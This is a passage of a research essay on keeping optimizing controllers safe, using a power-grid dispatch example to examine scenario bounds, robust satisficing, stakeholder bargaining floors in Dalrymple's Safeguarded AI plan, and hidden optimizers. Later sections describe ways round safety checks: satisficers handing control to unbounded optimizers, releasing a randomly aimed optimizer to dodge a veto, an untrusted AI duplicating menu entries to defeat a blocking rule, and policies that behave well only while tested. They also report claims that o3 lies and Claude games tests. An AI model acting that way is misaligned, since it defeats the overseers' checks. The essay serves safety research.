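Engineers can avoid assuming the shape of the distribution by using samples. In the scenario approach, they draw N past or simulated disturbances and find the cheapest plan that respects every limit in all N. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) sets out the classic guarantee, due to Calafiore and Campi. With confidence of at least 1 − β, the plan's true violation probability is at most ε if

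N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities that the optimizer can adjust. With ε at 1%, β at one in a million and d at 10, this comes to 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 samples. A later formula in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) reduces the requirement to 3,610.

The term d accounts for the extra samples that optimizing requires. If engineers had fixed the plan before looking at the samples, they would need only 1,375 samples without a violation for the same confidence. An optimizer that uses the samples to choose the plan needs more, because the plan may just happen to suit those samples. The bound is still modest because the problem is convex (roughly, any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, and the objective has no false minima). In a convex problem, at most d of the samples determine the optimal plan, and removing any of the others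 would leave it unchanged. This limits how closely the optimizer can fit its plan to the samples.

Engineers can maximize and still have a sound statistical guarantee if they collect enough data for the number of quantities the optimizer can adjust. With 10,000 adjustable quantities, the classic formula requires about 2 million samples. With ten quantities and an ε of 1 in 10,000, it requires about 476,000, which is 54 years of hourly records. The samples also have to be independent and come from the same distribution as future disturbances, but a grid changes over 54 years.

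Optimizing the weights of a neural-network controller is a non-convex problem, and so is deciding which power plants to switch on. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) shows that for some non-convex problems, the sampled solution can stay a fixed distance from the true optimum no matter how many samples engineers draw.

Recent software assesses a solution's risk after optimizing. *Scen-Opt* (2026) uses the solution's complexity, essentially the number of samples that determine it, to calculate upper and lower bounds on its risk. A plan that depends on three samples gets a better bound than one that depends on ten. If certain technical conditions fail, only the upper bound, which is the one needed for safety, remains valid.

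The scenario approach also makes the resulting controller random, since a different set of samples would produce a different plan at a different cost. Roald and colleagues consider this a drawback. The randomness provides little of a quantilizer's protection, because each plan is still the best one for its own samples. If none of the samples includes damage to the transformer's insulation, every set can lead to the same harmful plan.

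### Robust satisficing

One branch of the field does set a performance bar. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, reverse the usual question in robust optimization. Engineers normally decide how large an error to guard against, then minimize the cost under the worst error of that size. In robust satisficing they decide what cost they would accept, then make the plan as insensitive to error as possible. Formally, they choose the plan with the smallest κ such that

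expected cost under P − τ ≤ κ × d(P, P̂)

for every distribution P. Here τ is the target, P̂ is the distribution in the records, and d(P, P̂) is the distance between the two. Long and colleagues call κ the *fragility*. It limits how fast the overspend can grow as reality departs from the data.

Suppose that three dispatch schedules all pass the verifier, and that the distance is the average error in forecast demand.

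| Schedule | Daily cost if the records are right | Extra daily cost per MW of average error |
|---|---|---|
| A | £880,000 | £10,000 |
| B | £930,000 | £2,000 |
| C | £960,000 | £1,000 |

With a target of £950,000, schedule C is too expensive and B is less fragile than A, so robust satisficing chooses B. With a target of £900,000, only A qualifies, and with £1 million, robust satisficing chooses C. Robust optimization can make the same three choices. It chooses A if engineers guard against average errors below 6.25 MW, B between 6.25 and 30 MW, and C above 30 MW.

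Like Dalrymple's capped score of 2023, this method specifies what to do with the room that a bare performance bar leaves.

The published comparisons suggest that the main benefit of robust satisficing is ease of use. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) proves that, for a common class of learning problems, every target has an error size at which distributionally robust optimization gives the same solution. In the paper's simulated test, the two methods had similar errors at their best settings. But with settings up to 15% away from the best, the error rose as high as 0.30 for distributionally robust optimization and stayed around 0.125 for robust satisficing. Compared with ordinary optimization, robust satisficing helped most when data were scarce or conditions had changed a lot. After small changes it did no better, and a very cautious target made it slightly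 worse.

Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, tested robust satisficing on a stylized problem of investing in Bordeaux wines, with prices for only 27 vintages. In one example, ordinary optimization put the whole budget into the 1962 vintage because it had the highest predicted return of five, £2.49 per pound invested. It actually returned £2.17, while dividing the money equally would have returned £2.25. The 1962 vintage was the only one of the five that did worse than predicted. This is an example of the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. Over repeated trials, a version of robust satisficing that also allowed for errors in the prediction formula earned over 2% more than ordinary optimization, and its returns varied 13% less.

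The optimizer's curse also makes a maximizer choose one of the ten harmful dispatch plans, so these results are evidence that aiming slightly lower can improve the actual outcome. However, they come from business problems with moderate losses. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021) favor satisficing, but they write in *Robust Conic Satisficing* that classical robust optimization is well justified in engineering and may be less suitable for managing business risk.

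Robust satisficing is also a poor substitute for a safety limit. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which applies it to pricing, explains that the method allows a larger shortfall under distributions further from the records. A blackout from an unrecorded cause is a large loss under a distant distribution, where the method allows the largest shortfall. The constraint also applies to expected cost, so single outcomes can be much worse. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this second weakness by limiting the shortfall in each actual outcome according to how wrong the prediction was. A grid operator could sensibly keep the verified limit on harm and use fragility only to choose among the schedules that pass.

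The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also starts from an acceptable target, then chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error while still meeting that target. With a target of £950,000, A can tolerate an average error of 7 MW and B can tolerate 10, so the choice is again B. Its best-known critic, Moshe Sniedovich, objects that this measures robustness only around an initial estimate, which may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask more generally whether robust satisficing seems reasonable only because people tacitly assign probabilities to the errors, which severe uncertainty is supposed to rule out. In the grid example, tolerating 10 MW instead of 7 is valuable only if errors between 7 and 10 MW are reasonably likely.

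### Guarantees for learned controllers

The methods so far assume that engineers wrote the model or the controller themselves. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, review what guarantees remain when a program learns one or the other from data. For reinforcement learning without a model, their entry is "none intrinsic". Other combinations do better:

- A controller can learn a model that reports its own uncertainty, then leave a wider margin where it is less certain. Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating unknown functions, support probabilistic limits of this kind.
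- A neural network can learn to imitate a predictive controller that is too slow to run in real time. Extra margins absorb the errors in the imitation. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) is recent work in this area.
- An optimizer can tune a few settings of a controller whose structure engineers understand. The controller then keeps the guarantees that come with its structure.

Safety margins that grow with uncertainty discourage a maximizer from choosing plans that lead to unfamiliar conditions. If the model's predictions for a power line are accurate to within 2 MW in familiar conditions and 6 MW in unfamiliar ones, the controller has to leave three times the margin in unfamiliar conditions, which makes those plans less profitable. More data reduce the margin, and *Planning to Learn* (2026) combines robust control with a guarantee that this learning will continue.

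This works only if the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is right. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, a common method, becomes overconfident if engineers choose the wrong basic terms for the model. For example, a model with no term for insulation damage might predict the power flow through a heavily loaded transformer almost perfectly. Its estimated uncertainty would then be low and the safety margin narrow, even as the insulation deteriorated.

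### How far the experience carries over

Control engineering mostly supports the view that designers should let the optimizer work freely within verified limits. Schoellig and colleagues define the general problem as minimizing an objective subject to constraints, with no threshold for acceptable performance and no random choice among acceptable controllers. In Bienstock and colleagues' simulation, the cheapest dispatch overloaded power lines, so they tightened the limits and let the controller keep minimizing cost.

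Engineers give up some performance to guard against errors in the model. In the earlier example, a line built for 100 MW may carry only 80 when engineers know little about the forecast errors. A performance bar also gives up performance, but a margin does so to limit a specific quantity that engineers have identified as dangerous. The margin may also reduce hazards they didn't consider. The heat a line or transformer produces rises with the square of the current, so planning for 80 MW instead of 95 reduces the heating by about 29%, which would help old insulation even if nobody had thought about it. Engineers can't count on this benefit, because the next hazard they omit may not depend on how much power flows.

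These methods also differ in whether their guarantees would hold against an opponent who reacts to the controller. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that worst-case planning treats the wind as a drone's opponent, although the wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies. It proposes choosing among equally robust policies by how well they do in less hostile conditions. A tube would hold against an opponent who stayed within the bound, but chance constraints and scenario bounds need the errors to follow the same distribution whatever the controller does. That assumption is reasonable for weather but less so for people. Roald and colleagues note that intraday electricity trading can produce almost any distribution of errors, and traders can react to the grid operator's plans.

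In these systems the controller's search is limited too. A dispatch program chooses output levels for a fixed list of power plants, usually by solving a convex problem whose structure engineers understand. It can't write software, negotiate with a neighboring utility or find a kind of action that its designers left out of the model. Decades of safe operation are good evidence that tightened limits work for such optimizers, but much weaker evidence that they would work for a general-purpose AI system searching over every controller it can write.

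## Does a status-quo floor agreed by stakeholders limit ambition?

The dispatch examples have treated cost as the objective, as a grid company might. But the people who depend on a national grid want different things. Households may want fewer power cuts, factories lower bills, and villages below a hydroelectric dam a steady river. Dalrymple's proposals would let these stakeholders set the objective and settle their differences through a bargaining rule. If the status quo continues when they fail to agree, nobody has a reason to accept a plan that leaves them worse off. This *status-quo floor* rules out plans that hurt any participant in the bargaining, but a plan of any size can pass if every participant gains.

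### From people's wishes to a single plan

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, written by Kolly and Segerie and proofread by Dalrymple, explains how this would work in the Open Agency Architecture. Language models called elicitors help people state what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some also look for extreme situations in which every stated wish is met but people would still be unhappy. Developers then produce several candidate policies and calculate each one's expected utility for every stakeholder, and a bargaining solver picks one.

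A 2023 roadmap for a prototype, by Turan, Collins and colleagues, describes the first step in more detail. The software asks people which features of a decision they care about and suggests a way to measure each one. For fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. People then weight each feature, and the weighted sum is their utility. Turan and colleagues favor Nash bargaining for combining the utilities.

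### Four plans and three rules

Suppose a grid company and its households are choosing among four plans. The numbers are each side's gain over the status quo, in its own units of utility.

| Plan | Company's gain | Households' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 20 | −1 | Below the floor |

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the plan with the largest product of gains among those that leave nobody below the status quo. Here that plan is B. Choosing the largest sum of gains would instead select D, with a total of 19. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes the sum as the most commonly accepted method and the Nash product as an important, often ignored alternative driven by agreement.

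The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* aims to give each side the same share of its maximum possible gain above the floor. The company could gain at most 10 and the households at most 5. No single plan gives both sides the same share, but choosing A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 gives each side 73% of its maximum on average.

A satisficer that required a gain of 3 for each side could stop at C. Both bargaining rules exclude C because B is better for everyone.

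If every gain were 1,000 times larger, the Nash solution would still be B, even if the original plan changed a few schedules and the new version rebuilt a continent's energy system. Nash designed his rule so that the units in which each side measures its utility don't matter, which avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. But this also means that the rule doesn't limit how large a change can be. If both versions of B were available, the rule would choose the larger one. The score in Dalrymple's 2023 list does limit the size of changes, because it falls as the world diverges from its expected course.

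### How a random draw can bring back a vetoed plan

The floor doesn't necessarily exclude D. When the possible decisions don't form a convex set, Turan and colleagues apply the Nash rule to lotteries. Their method first lists the Pareto-optimal decisions, then finds the best probability for each. D is on that list because no other plan gives the company as much. With the status quo as the fallback, the best lottery chooses D about 20% of the time and B the rest. The company gains 8.8 on average and the households gain 3.8. The product of these gains is 33.4, compared with 30 for B alone. The households gain on average, but about one time in five they get the plan they would have vetoed. Designers who want to exclude D have to apply the floor to each plan in the lottery.

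The roadmap's existing code doesn't use the status quo. Dalrymple wrote it for two parties, with a fallback called Random Dictator, in which a randomly chosen party gets its favorite plan. The company would choose D and the households B, for average gains of 13 and 2. No lottery improves on this for both sides, so the bargain ends in a coin toss between B and D.

If the households lost 20 under D instead of 1, the same method would leave them with an average loss of about 6. Random Dictator may be attractive because nobody has to define the status quo, but it guarantees each party a share of the power to decide, not protection from loss.

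### Whose status quo counts

Dalrymple's earlier post on what he calls AI neorealism, *Threat Model*, applies a floor to a different choice, that of the best strategy for building an AI system that ends the acute risk period without creating catastrophic risks "worse than the status quo". A good strategy has to be a strong Pareto improvement over the default for a large enough coalition, roughly a weighted majority, of the people who make the important decisions about AI. He judges the improvement by the preferences they would have if they were well informed.

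This floor protects members of the coalition, such as governments and AI companies, but doesn't specify what happens to everyone else. It applies to the coalition's choice of AI strategy, so a strategy could meet it and produce an AI system whose own objective has no floor, or has one that covers many more people.

ARIA hasn't chosen a bargaining rule. In its October 2024 call for proposals on the social side of Safeguarded AI (TA1.4), it listed "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the open problems and asked how to elicit societal risk curves. The nuclear and aviation industries use these curves to limit how often accidents of each size may happen. A society might accept an accident that kills ten people once in 10,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 only once in 10 million years. Such a curve restricts large disasters more than small ones, but it doesn't limit large changes that are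 harmless according to the model. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps bargaining as a goal and adds the case where information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

The limit on harm in Dalrymple's first ARIA thesis is a related floor. To check it, a verifier in effect runs the model twice with the same weather, demand and other unknowns, once with the controller acting and once with it doing nothing. It counts a harm only if it occurs in the first run and not in the second:

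P(harmed with the controller, and unharmed without it) ≤ p.

Suppose a customer relies on a ventilator at home, and the model contains 10,000 equally likely weeks. Without the controller, a power cut harms her in 30 of them. With it, she is harmed in only six, four of which are among the original 30 and two of which are new. The specification counts only the two new ones, so if p is 1 in 10,000, the verifier rejects the controller, even though it cuts her risk of harm to a fifth. She would probably have accepted it, and a bargaining rule based on her expected utility would probably have allowed it too.

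The specification is this strict so that a controller can't offset an injury to one person by preventing injuries to others, for example by sacrificing a district to save lives elsewhere. It is also saturable and, like the bargaining floor, doesn't determine the size of the plan.

The result depends on what "nothing" means. If it means that the controller sends no orders to power plants, the grid fails in every simulated week and the customer is always harmed in the second run. Every controller would then pass, because none could cause a new harm. A more useful baseline leaves the human operators in charge. After several years of automation, those operators may have retired or lost practice. The baseline would then be worse, and a controller could pass despite causing harm that would once have made it fail.

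### A baseline that moves

The status quo can also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the controller. Suppose that without new investment, ageing equipment will leave the company and the households each 10 points worse off than today. Every gain in the table rises by 10 when measured against that future. D now gives the households a gain of 9, so it passes, and its product of 270 is the highest of the four. The households would still end up 1 point worse off than today.

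Designers could instead freeze the baseline at today's conditions. That would exclude D, but if every feasible plan leaves somebody worse off than today, it would exclude every plan, and the equipment would go on ageing. The problem with using the default future as the baseline is most serious in the situation for which Dalrymple devised his plan. If that future includes a high chance of catastrophe, almost any plan that reduces the chance is an improvement for everyone, however much power it gives to the AI system.

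People can also move the baseline deliberately. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the disagreement point as the result of the fallback strategies that the parties would follow if talks failed. Suppose the company can credibly threaten to impose a loss of 100 on the households if they refuse to agree, without losing anything itself. Compared with that outcome, D gives the households a gain of 99, and it has the highest Nash product by a wide margin. A status quo that nobody can change during the talks removes this incentive to make threats, which is a good reason to prefer it to a fallback that the parties choose.

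### Costs that the bargain leaves out

Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be: countries, religions, companies, or perhaps people not yet born. They add that someone has to decide how to represent each group, how much weight to give it, and how to measure its gains and losses. In the first ARIA thesis, Dalrymple acknowledges a substantial risk that specifications won't reflect everyone they affect, which is why the programme includes TA1.4.

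Such omissions do more harm when the bargainer maximizes. A fifth plan might run the dam at full power whenever prices are high. The company gains 12 and the households gain 8, but the villages downstream lose 50. If the villages have no seat in the bargaining, the plan's product is 96, which easily beats B. A strong search tends to find such plans, just as it tends to find gaps in a world model, because moving harm onto people without a seat raises the scores of those who have one. The bargaining also ignores harm to the fish in the river unless the utility of someone with a seat includes them.

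*Bargaining Over Bias* simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating the fairness settings of an AI system. It measures success by the stakeholders' satisfaction in the negotiation, which it distinguishes from outcomes for the groups the system affects.

An optimizer can also exploit errors in the utilities of people who do have a seat. Suppose a household tells the software that an hour without power is as bad for it as paying £20. That may be accurate for the short outages it has experienced. With the linear weights in the 2023 roadmap, 500 hours without power would count as being as bad as paying £10,000. A plan that cuts the household off for three weeks and pays it £12,000 appears to make it £2,000 better off, so the plan meets the floor. A random draw from ordinary schedules would be very unlikely to produce that plan, but an optimizer searching for cheap ways to satisfy the household might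 well find it.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* proposes a method that needs less information. The mediator asks only which direction each party would most like to move from the current proposal, and the proposal shifts accordingly. If people answer afresh at each step, the household could object once the cuts became long, whereas a fixed weight of £20 an hour would stay the same however long they were. The method still continues until no small change would help everyone, so it improves the information but doesn't limit how far the plan goes. It would also require many questions, and Levine, Franklin and colleagues describe agreement among diverse stakeholders as costly and slow to secure at scale, even for advanced AI.

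### What a floor keeps out

Defenders can reply that the floor excludes the outcomes people fear most. An AI system that seized all the power plants, or turned the countryside into solar farms for its own computers, would leave nearly every stakeholder worse off. Kolly and Segerie's list of limits for the system includes "ambition boundedness", which means respecting the boundaries of existing entities. A system could stay within that limit and still carry out a very large project, such as building a new grid on land that people had willingly sold.

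Large plans also affect more people, any of whom might veto them. If a plan has an independent 1% chance of making each stakeholder worse off, it leaves 100 stakeholders unharmed 37% of the time and 1,000 stakeholders unharmed about once in 23,000 attempts. A floor that covers many stakeholders may therefore limit the size of plans in practice, even though size doesn't appear in the formula. Compensation weakens this effect, because a larger surplus can compensate more of the people who would otherwise object. If utilities were in pounds and D were 1,000 times larger, the company would gain £20,000 and the households would lose £1,000. The company could then pay the households £2,000, and everyone would be better off.

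Dalrymple's own reason for the floor is political. Decision-makers can agree to a strategy they expect to gain from, and he is optimistic about negotiations over strategies that meet the floor, even if they aren't fully competitive by the usual standards. He thinks a strategy that doesn't meet it would need unrealistic victories in governance. This is a good argument for making sure the plan doesn't leave rivals worse off, but rivals have no particular reason to insist that it be modest.

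### Vetoes and the first results from ARIA's projects

ARIA set aside £3.4 million for the first phase of TA1.4 and funded six teams, whose projects range from AI that follows the law to privacy-preserving verification. Markus Brill leads the team studying how to combine people's safety preferences, and SatisfIA's Jobst Heitzig is a member.

ARIA has supported one result that replaces bargaining with a good-enough rule. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, give each stakeholder a minimum standard, which is often the performance of the current system. Their algorithm proposes a lottery over the available options, and each stakeholder it consults only accepts or rejects. It either finds a lottery that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. In their example, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders:

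| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery of 25%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

When a stakeholder rejects a proposal, the algorithm finds exactly which lotteries that person would accept by repeatedly halving the range between an acceptable option and an unacceptable one. It then proposes a new lottery that satisfies everyone it has questioned this way. When there are few options and very many stakeholders, a randomized version needs to question only a small fraction of the stakeholders in detail, but the total number of questions must still grow with the number of stakeholders.

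The algorithm can still push the result towards one option. Among the lotteries that satisfy the answers so far, it always chooses the one that gives the first option on the list the highest probability. In the example, that lottery gives Option 1 about 30% and leaves the second and third stakeholders exactly at their minimums. If the first option is the most ambitious, the result is as ambitious as the floor allows. Listing the current system first would instead maximize the probability of keeping it.

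Sometimes no lottery satisfies every stakeholder. If one wants Option 1 at least 60% of the time and another wants Option 2 at least 60% of the time, the algorithm detects that agreement is impossible. Choo and colleagues argue that developers should then look for safer options to add to the menu. The alternative, finding a lottery that satisfies as many stakeholders as possible, is NP-hard even with complete information about what everyone wants.

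Brill's team has looked at what could replace unanimity. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options deserve society's consent. One example they mention is deciding which actions a grid controller may take without human approval. Their data suggest that requiring unanimity often rules out every option. At least one option had everyone's approval in 175 of 319 cases where people judged AI answers to ethical questions. No option did in any of nine political elections, or in any of 60 cases built from a survey of 301 people about who should receive a donated kidney.

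Dong and colleagues therefore give groups a veto that grows with their size. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and rank it low enough. In their preferred version, if s people out of n object and everyone else approves, the objectors can block an option they all rank in the bottom s/(n − s) of the options. With 100 people, that means about the bottom 1% for one objector, 25% for 20, and 67% for 40. No option passes without the approval of at least half the people.

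In Dong and colleagues' tests, simple majority approval admitted options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 ethical cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, while their preferred version never did. That version removes the lone veto by giving up the guarantee that no individual loses, so a grid that used it would still need the separate limit on harm to each person. They also assume that people report their preferences truthfully, although anyone who understood the rule might exaggerate to block more options.

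Another weakness is that whoever writes the menu can get a harmful plan past the rule by listing it more than once. Suppose 20 people out of 100 rank one harmful plan last of ten, and the other 80 approve of it. The 20 can block it because they consider nine-tenths of the menu better. If an untrusted AI system lists the plan three times, with differences nobody cares about, they consider only nine of the twelve entries better. That is exactly three-quarters, and blocking requires more than three-quarters, so all three copies pass. People would have to merge duplicates before voting to prevent this counting problem, which also affects quantilizers.

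Dong and colleagues' rule returns every option that deserves consent and leaves the final choice to a later stage. A maximizer at that stage could still choose the most ambitious of those options.

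## Can a satisficing verified controller contain an unbounded optimizer?

A performance bar and a random draw both limit the search that designers run before deployment, but not what the chosen controller does afterwards. A controller accepted as good enough could start another program that cuts costs without limit. A neural network controller could also run its own search in pursuit of a goal it acquired in training. Both cases involve an *optimizing subprocess*, which is a part of a policy, or something the policy builds, that searches for ways to achieve a goal.

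A satisficing threshold can't exclude a maximizer, or a controller whose only action is to start a maximizer and hand over the controls, because it only sets a minimum and both reach it.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

Stuart Armstrong made a similar argument in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If U is the utility and E is the expected value, then in general

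E(U if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U if a satisficer of U exists),

because the maximizer always makes the best available decision and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer that can rewrite itself therefore has an easy way to reach its threshold. It can turn itself into a maximizer and leave the rest to that. Armstrong concluded that people should expect satisficers to be about as dangerous as maximizers, unless designers have written very good rules against such plans.

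Suppose the grid controller accepts any plan with a daily cost of £950,000 or less, and is allowed to install software. It could spend hours computing a schedule that meets this threshold. It could also use one command to install a program that minimizes cost and give that program authority over every power plant, which would bring the daily cost down to £880,000. Both plans meet the threshold, and the second takes less work.

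Several readers correctly objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to rewrite itself, but it has no reason to avoid doing so either. One reader also found a case where a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she can expect only 8.5 when she enters. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the nine, and her expectation rises to 9.

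Sally has this problem because she makes one decision at a time. An agent that picked a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the nine. Designers who choose a complete controller by its overall performance are also picking a whole strategy in advance, so they needn't worry that the performance threshold will force the controller to rewrite itself. However, the threshold still does not rule out a controller just because it builds a maximizer.

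Defining "enough" differently might help. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. If paperclips beyond the ninth counted for nothing, the same gamble would be almost worthless. A reader suggested an upper limit, so that an expected total between 8 and 11 is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Building an ordinary maximizer would then be a mistake, because it would overshoot. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a related idea, in which the agent aims for a target value instead of the highest one.

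Armstrong replied that such an agent is still a maximizer, but with a bounded utility function. A cost target of £930,000 to £950,000 a day excludes the program that cuts costs to £880,000. But it still rewards taking over more power plants to make success more certain, as does the yes-or-no goal of avoiding a winter blackout.

### Armstrong's attempts at a limited satisficer

By 2015, Armstrong thought the usual definition of a satisficer was too loose. People imagine an agent that makes a modest effort and disturbs little else, so he made that a requirement. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, he proposed that a satisficer with goal u should not effectively help a maximizer of u or effectively resist a minimizer of u, and should avoid large impacts for small gains. A grid controller with these properties would not install the cost-minimizing program or resist an operator who wanted to switch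 it off and run the grid expensively.

*Creating a satisficer* (2015) sketches a way to get such an agent without listing every harm. One AI system, which aims to raise u and lower another quantity v, designs the satisficer before learning what u and v are. A second system, which mainly aims to raise v, can veto the design. The first system therefore has a reason to avoid any design that raises v, and the second will veto any design that lowers it. Since v could be almost anything, the satisficer should leave nearly everything except u unchanged.

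A commenter with the username jessicata found a way around this. The satisficer could release a powerful optimizer whose goal is chosen at random, with probabilities set so that the expected value of almost every v stays the same. Suppose v is the area of forest, and the expected area without the satisficer is 100 units. A coin toss could decide between an optimizer that expands the forest to 200 units and one that clears it completely. The average is still 100, so the plan is acceptable under both AI systems' goals, but an unbounded optimizer takes over whichever way the coin lands. To avoid this, designers have to limit the range of outcomes as well as the average.

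A reader of *Defining a limited satisficer* suggested that the agent consider plans in order of effort and side effects. To darken a room, it would try the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. This rule is sensible for physical projects but less reliable for software, because copying and starting an optimizer takes very little effort. That plan would come near the top of the list unless the measure of side effects included everything the optimizer did next.

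### Goals acquired in training

Training can also produce an optimizer that nobody decided to build. It adjusts a neural network until the network performs well, and one way to perform well is to search for good actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a learned algorithm that does this a *mesa-optimizer*. The paper identifies two problems: mesa-optimizers may arise when nobody wants them, and their goals may differ from the training objective. This mismatch is known as the inner alignment problem.

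For example, suppose cheap power nearly always came through a northern line in the training data. A network trained to cut costs might learn to search for schedules that keep that line full. It would save money throughout training and meet the threshold. If cheap power later came from the south, the network would still fill the northern line.

A controller can also meet a bar on average cost despite serious lapses. Suppose a network normally runs the grid for £940,000 a day, but in one hour out of every 10,000 it pursues some other goal and does £1 million of damage. That adds an average of £100 an hour, or £2,400 a day, which brings the average daily cost to £942,400 and still meets the £950,000 bar.

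*Risks from Learned Optimization* described its own argument as "still only speculative". In an early comment, davidad noted that the learned optimizers researchers had demonstrated only searched for an internal representation that fitted their data, not for ways to bring about outcomes in the world. He predicted that researchers would find learned optimizers that did search for such ways. Researchers, including Bush and colleagues in a 2025 study, have now found some evidence of planning in networks that nobody designed to plan.

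In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple offers more evidence that training can give models traits their developers didn't intend. He calls OpenAI's o3 model a pathological liar and blames training that rewarded it for satisfying automatic checkers. Anthropic sometimes told Claude during training that breaking rules in a test was acceptable, and he thinks this taught it to treat tests as games, which would explain its ruthlessness in simulated businesses. He offers no experiment to confirm either explanation. Even if he is right, a model can have a bad habit without internally searching for ways to reach a goal.

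His explanation of o3 raises a concern for guaranteed-safe AI, though. A developer who trains a network until the verifier accepts it is also rewarding it for satisfying an automatic checker. A correct proof-checker won't accept an invalid proof, but training could still favor networks that exploit gaps in the specification.

### What a random draw does about hidden optimizers

The quantilizer's bound applies to hidden optimizers as to any other unmodelled harm. If a share r of the policies in the base distribution contain a harmful optimizing subprocess, the chance of drawing one is at most r/q. The protection therefore depends on how rare such policies are in the base distribution.

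If the candidates are weekly schedules that human operators wrote, the share with a harmful goal, r, is zero, because a list of power levels can't search for anything. But suppose developers train 1,000 networks from different random starting points and sample one from the best tenth. If 1% of the networks have a harmful goal, the chance of drawing one could be as high as 10%. If 10% of them do, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Developers also can't measure r, since nobody can yet reliably identify a network's goals.

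Networks trained on the same data by the same method may share their faults. If all 1,000 acquired the same goal, picking one at random is no safer than picking the best.

Human records don't entirely solve the problem when the controller can install software. Operators already use programs that minimize cost, so "install an optimizer" is an ordinary action. If the base distribution puts a general-purpose AI system in the same category, the bound will depend on the safety record of much more limited dispatch software.

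### Dalrymple's reply: verify the behavior

Dalrymple argues that the verifier doesn't need to know whether a policy contains an optimizer. In the questions and answers below his 2022 draft, he describes inner misalignment as one story about why a capable system might behave badly in situations unlike its training. The harm comes from the bad behavior, and he argues that model-checking could rule out that behavior entirely, relative to the formal specification, whether it comes from a mesa-optimizer, deliberate deception or a goal that the network generalized wrongly. He contrasts this with ordinary debugging, in which engineers fix faults one at a time as they find them.

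Suppose the network that keeps the northern line full overloads it only when demand is higher than anything in the records. Tests on past data will never reveal this. But a proof has to cover every level of demand that the world model allows, so if the model allows demand that high, the verifier will reject the network, even if the developers never suspected a problem with the northern line.

This is a strong reply, and it also covers a policy that behaves well only while it detects that it is being tested. If the verifier checks every observation the controller could receive, that includes the observations the policy treats as signs of real operation.

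The cause of the behavior matters again wherever the world model has a gap. A policy without goals of its own will enter the gap only as often as its ordinary work takes it there, but a policy that searches for something the specification doesn't protect may go there repeatedly because the proof doesn't restrict it there.

A controller that can start other programs is also much harder to model, because the verifier has to account for whatever those programs do. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, so the verifier would have to reject any controller that might start a program it can't analyze.

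### Is finding the policy the whole problem?

A commenter on the 2022 draft, who was relaying the plan without defending it, listed two difficulties that seemed obvious. The first was that finding a suitable policy is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI". In the commenter's strawberry example, the policy that satisfies the theorem is probably a highly capable general AI. Before anyone could prove that it only puts two strawberries on a plate and shuts down, somebody would have to build an AI that does this. The second was that the search for a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. The commenter still thought that a theorem of this kind would be worth having.

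Nate Soares raised a related objection to Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into separate services. Soares argued that either the services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem. davidad replied that his architecture puts the general intelligence in the planning stage, where formal specifications and model-checking direct it towards the right objective. He accepted that this sidesteps the central problem if that problem is to build a system that humanity could happily defer to forever.

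Dalrymple's answer addresses trust better than it addresses the difficulty of finding an acceptable policy. If the verifier is sound, people don't have to trust whatever found the policy, but the search is no easier. If every capable policy the search produces has harmful goals, the verifier will reject them all, and the developers will have nothing to deploy.

How serious this is depends on the task. A very capable AI system might search for next week's dispatch schedule, but the grid company deploys a table of numbers. The controller in the 2022 draft has the much larger task of keeping humanity safe until better methods exist. Kolly and Segerie explain that its top-level policy would work almost like an AGI, writing reward functions, using them to train narrower agents, and deploying and monitoring those agents. The commenter's objection fully applies to this controller because building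 optimizers is part of its job.

### What a capable policy must have learned

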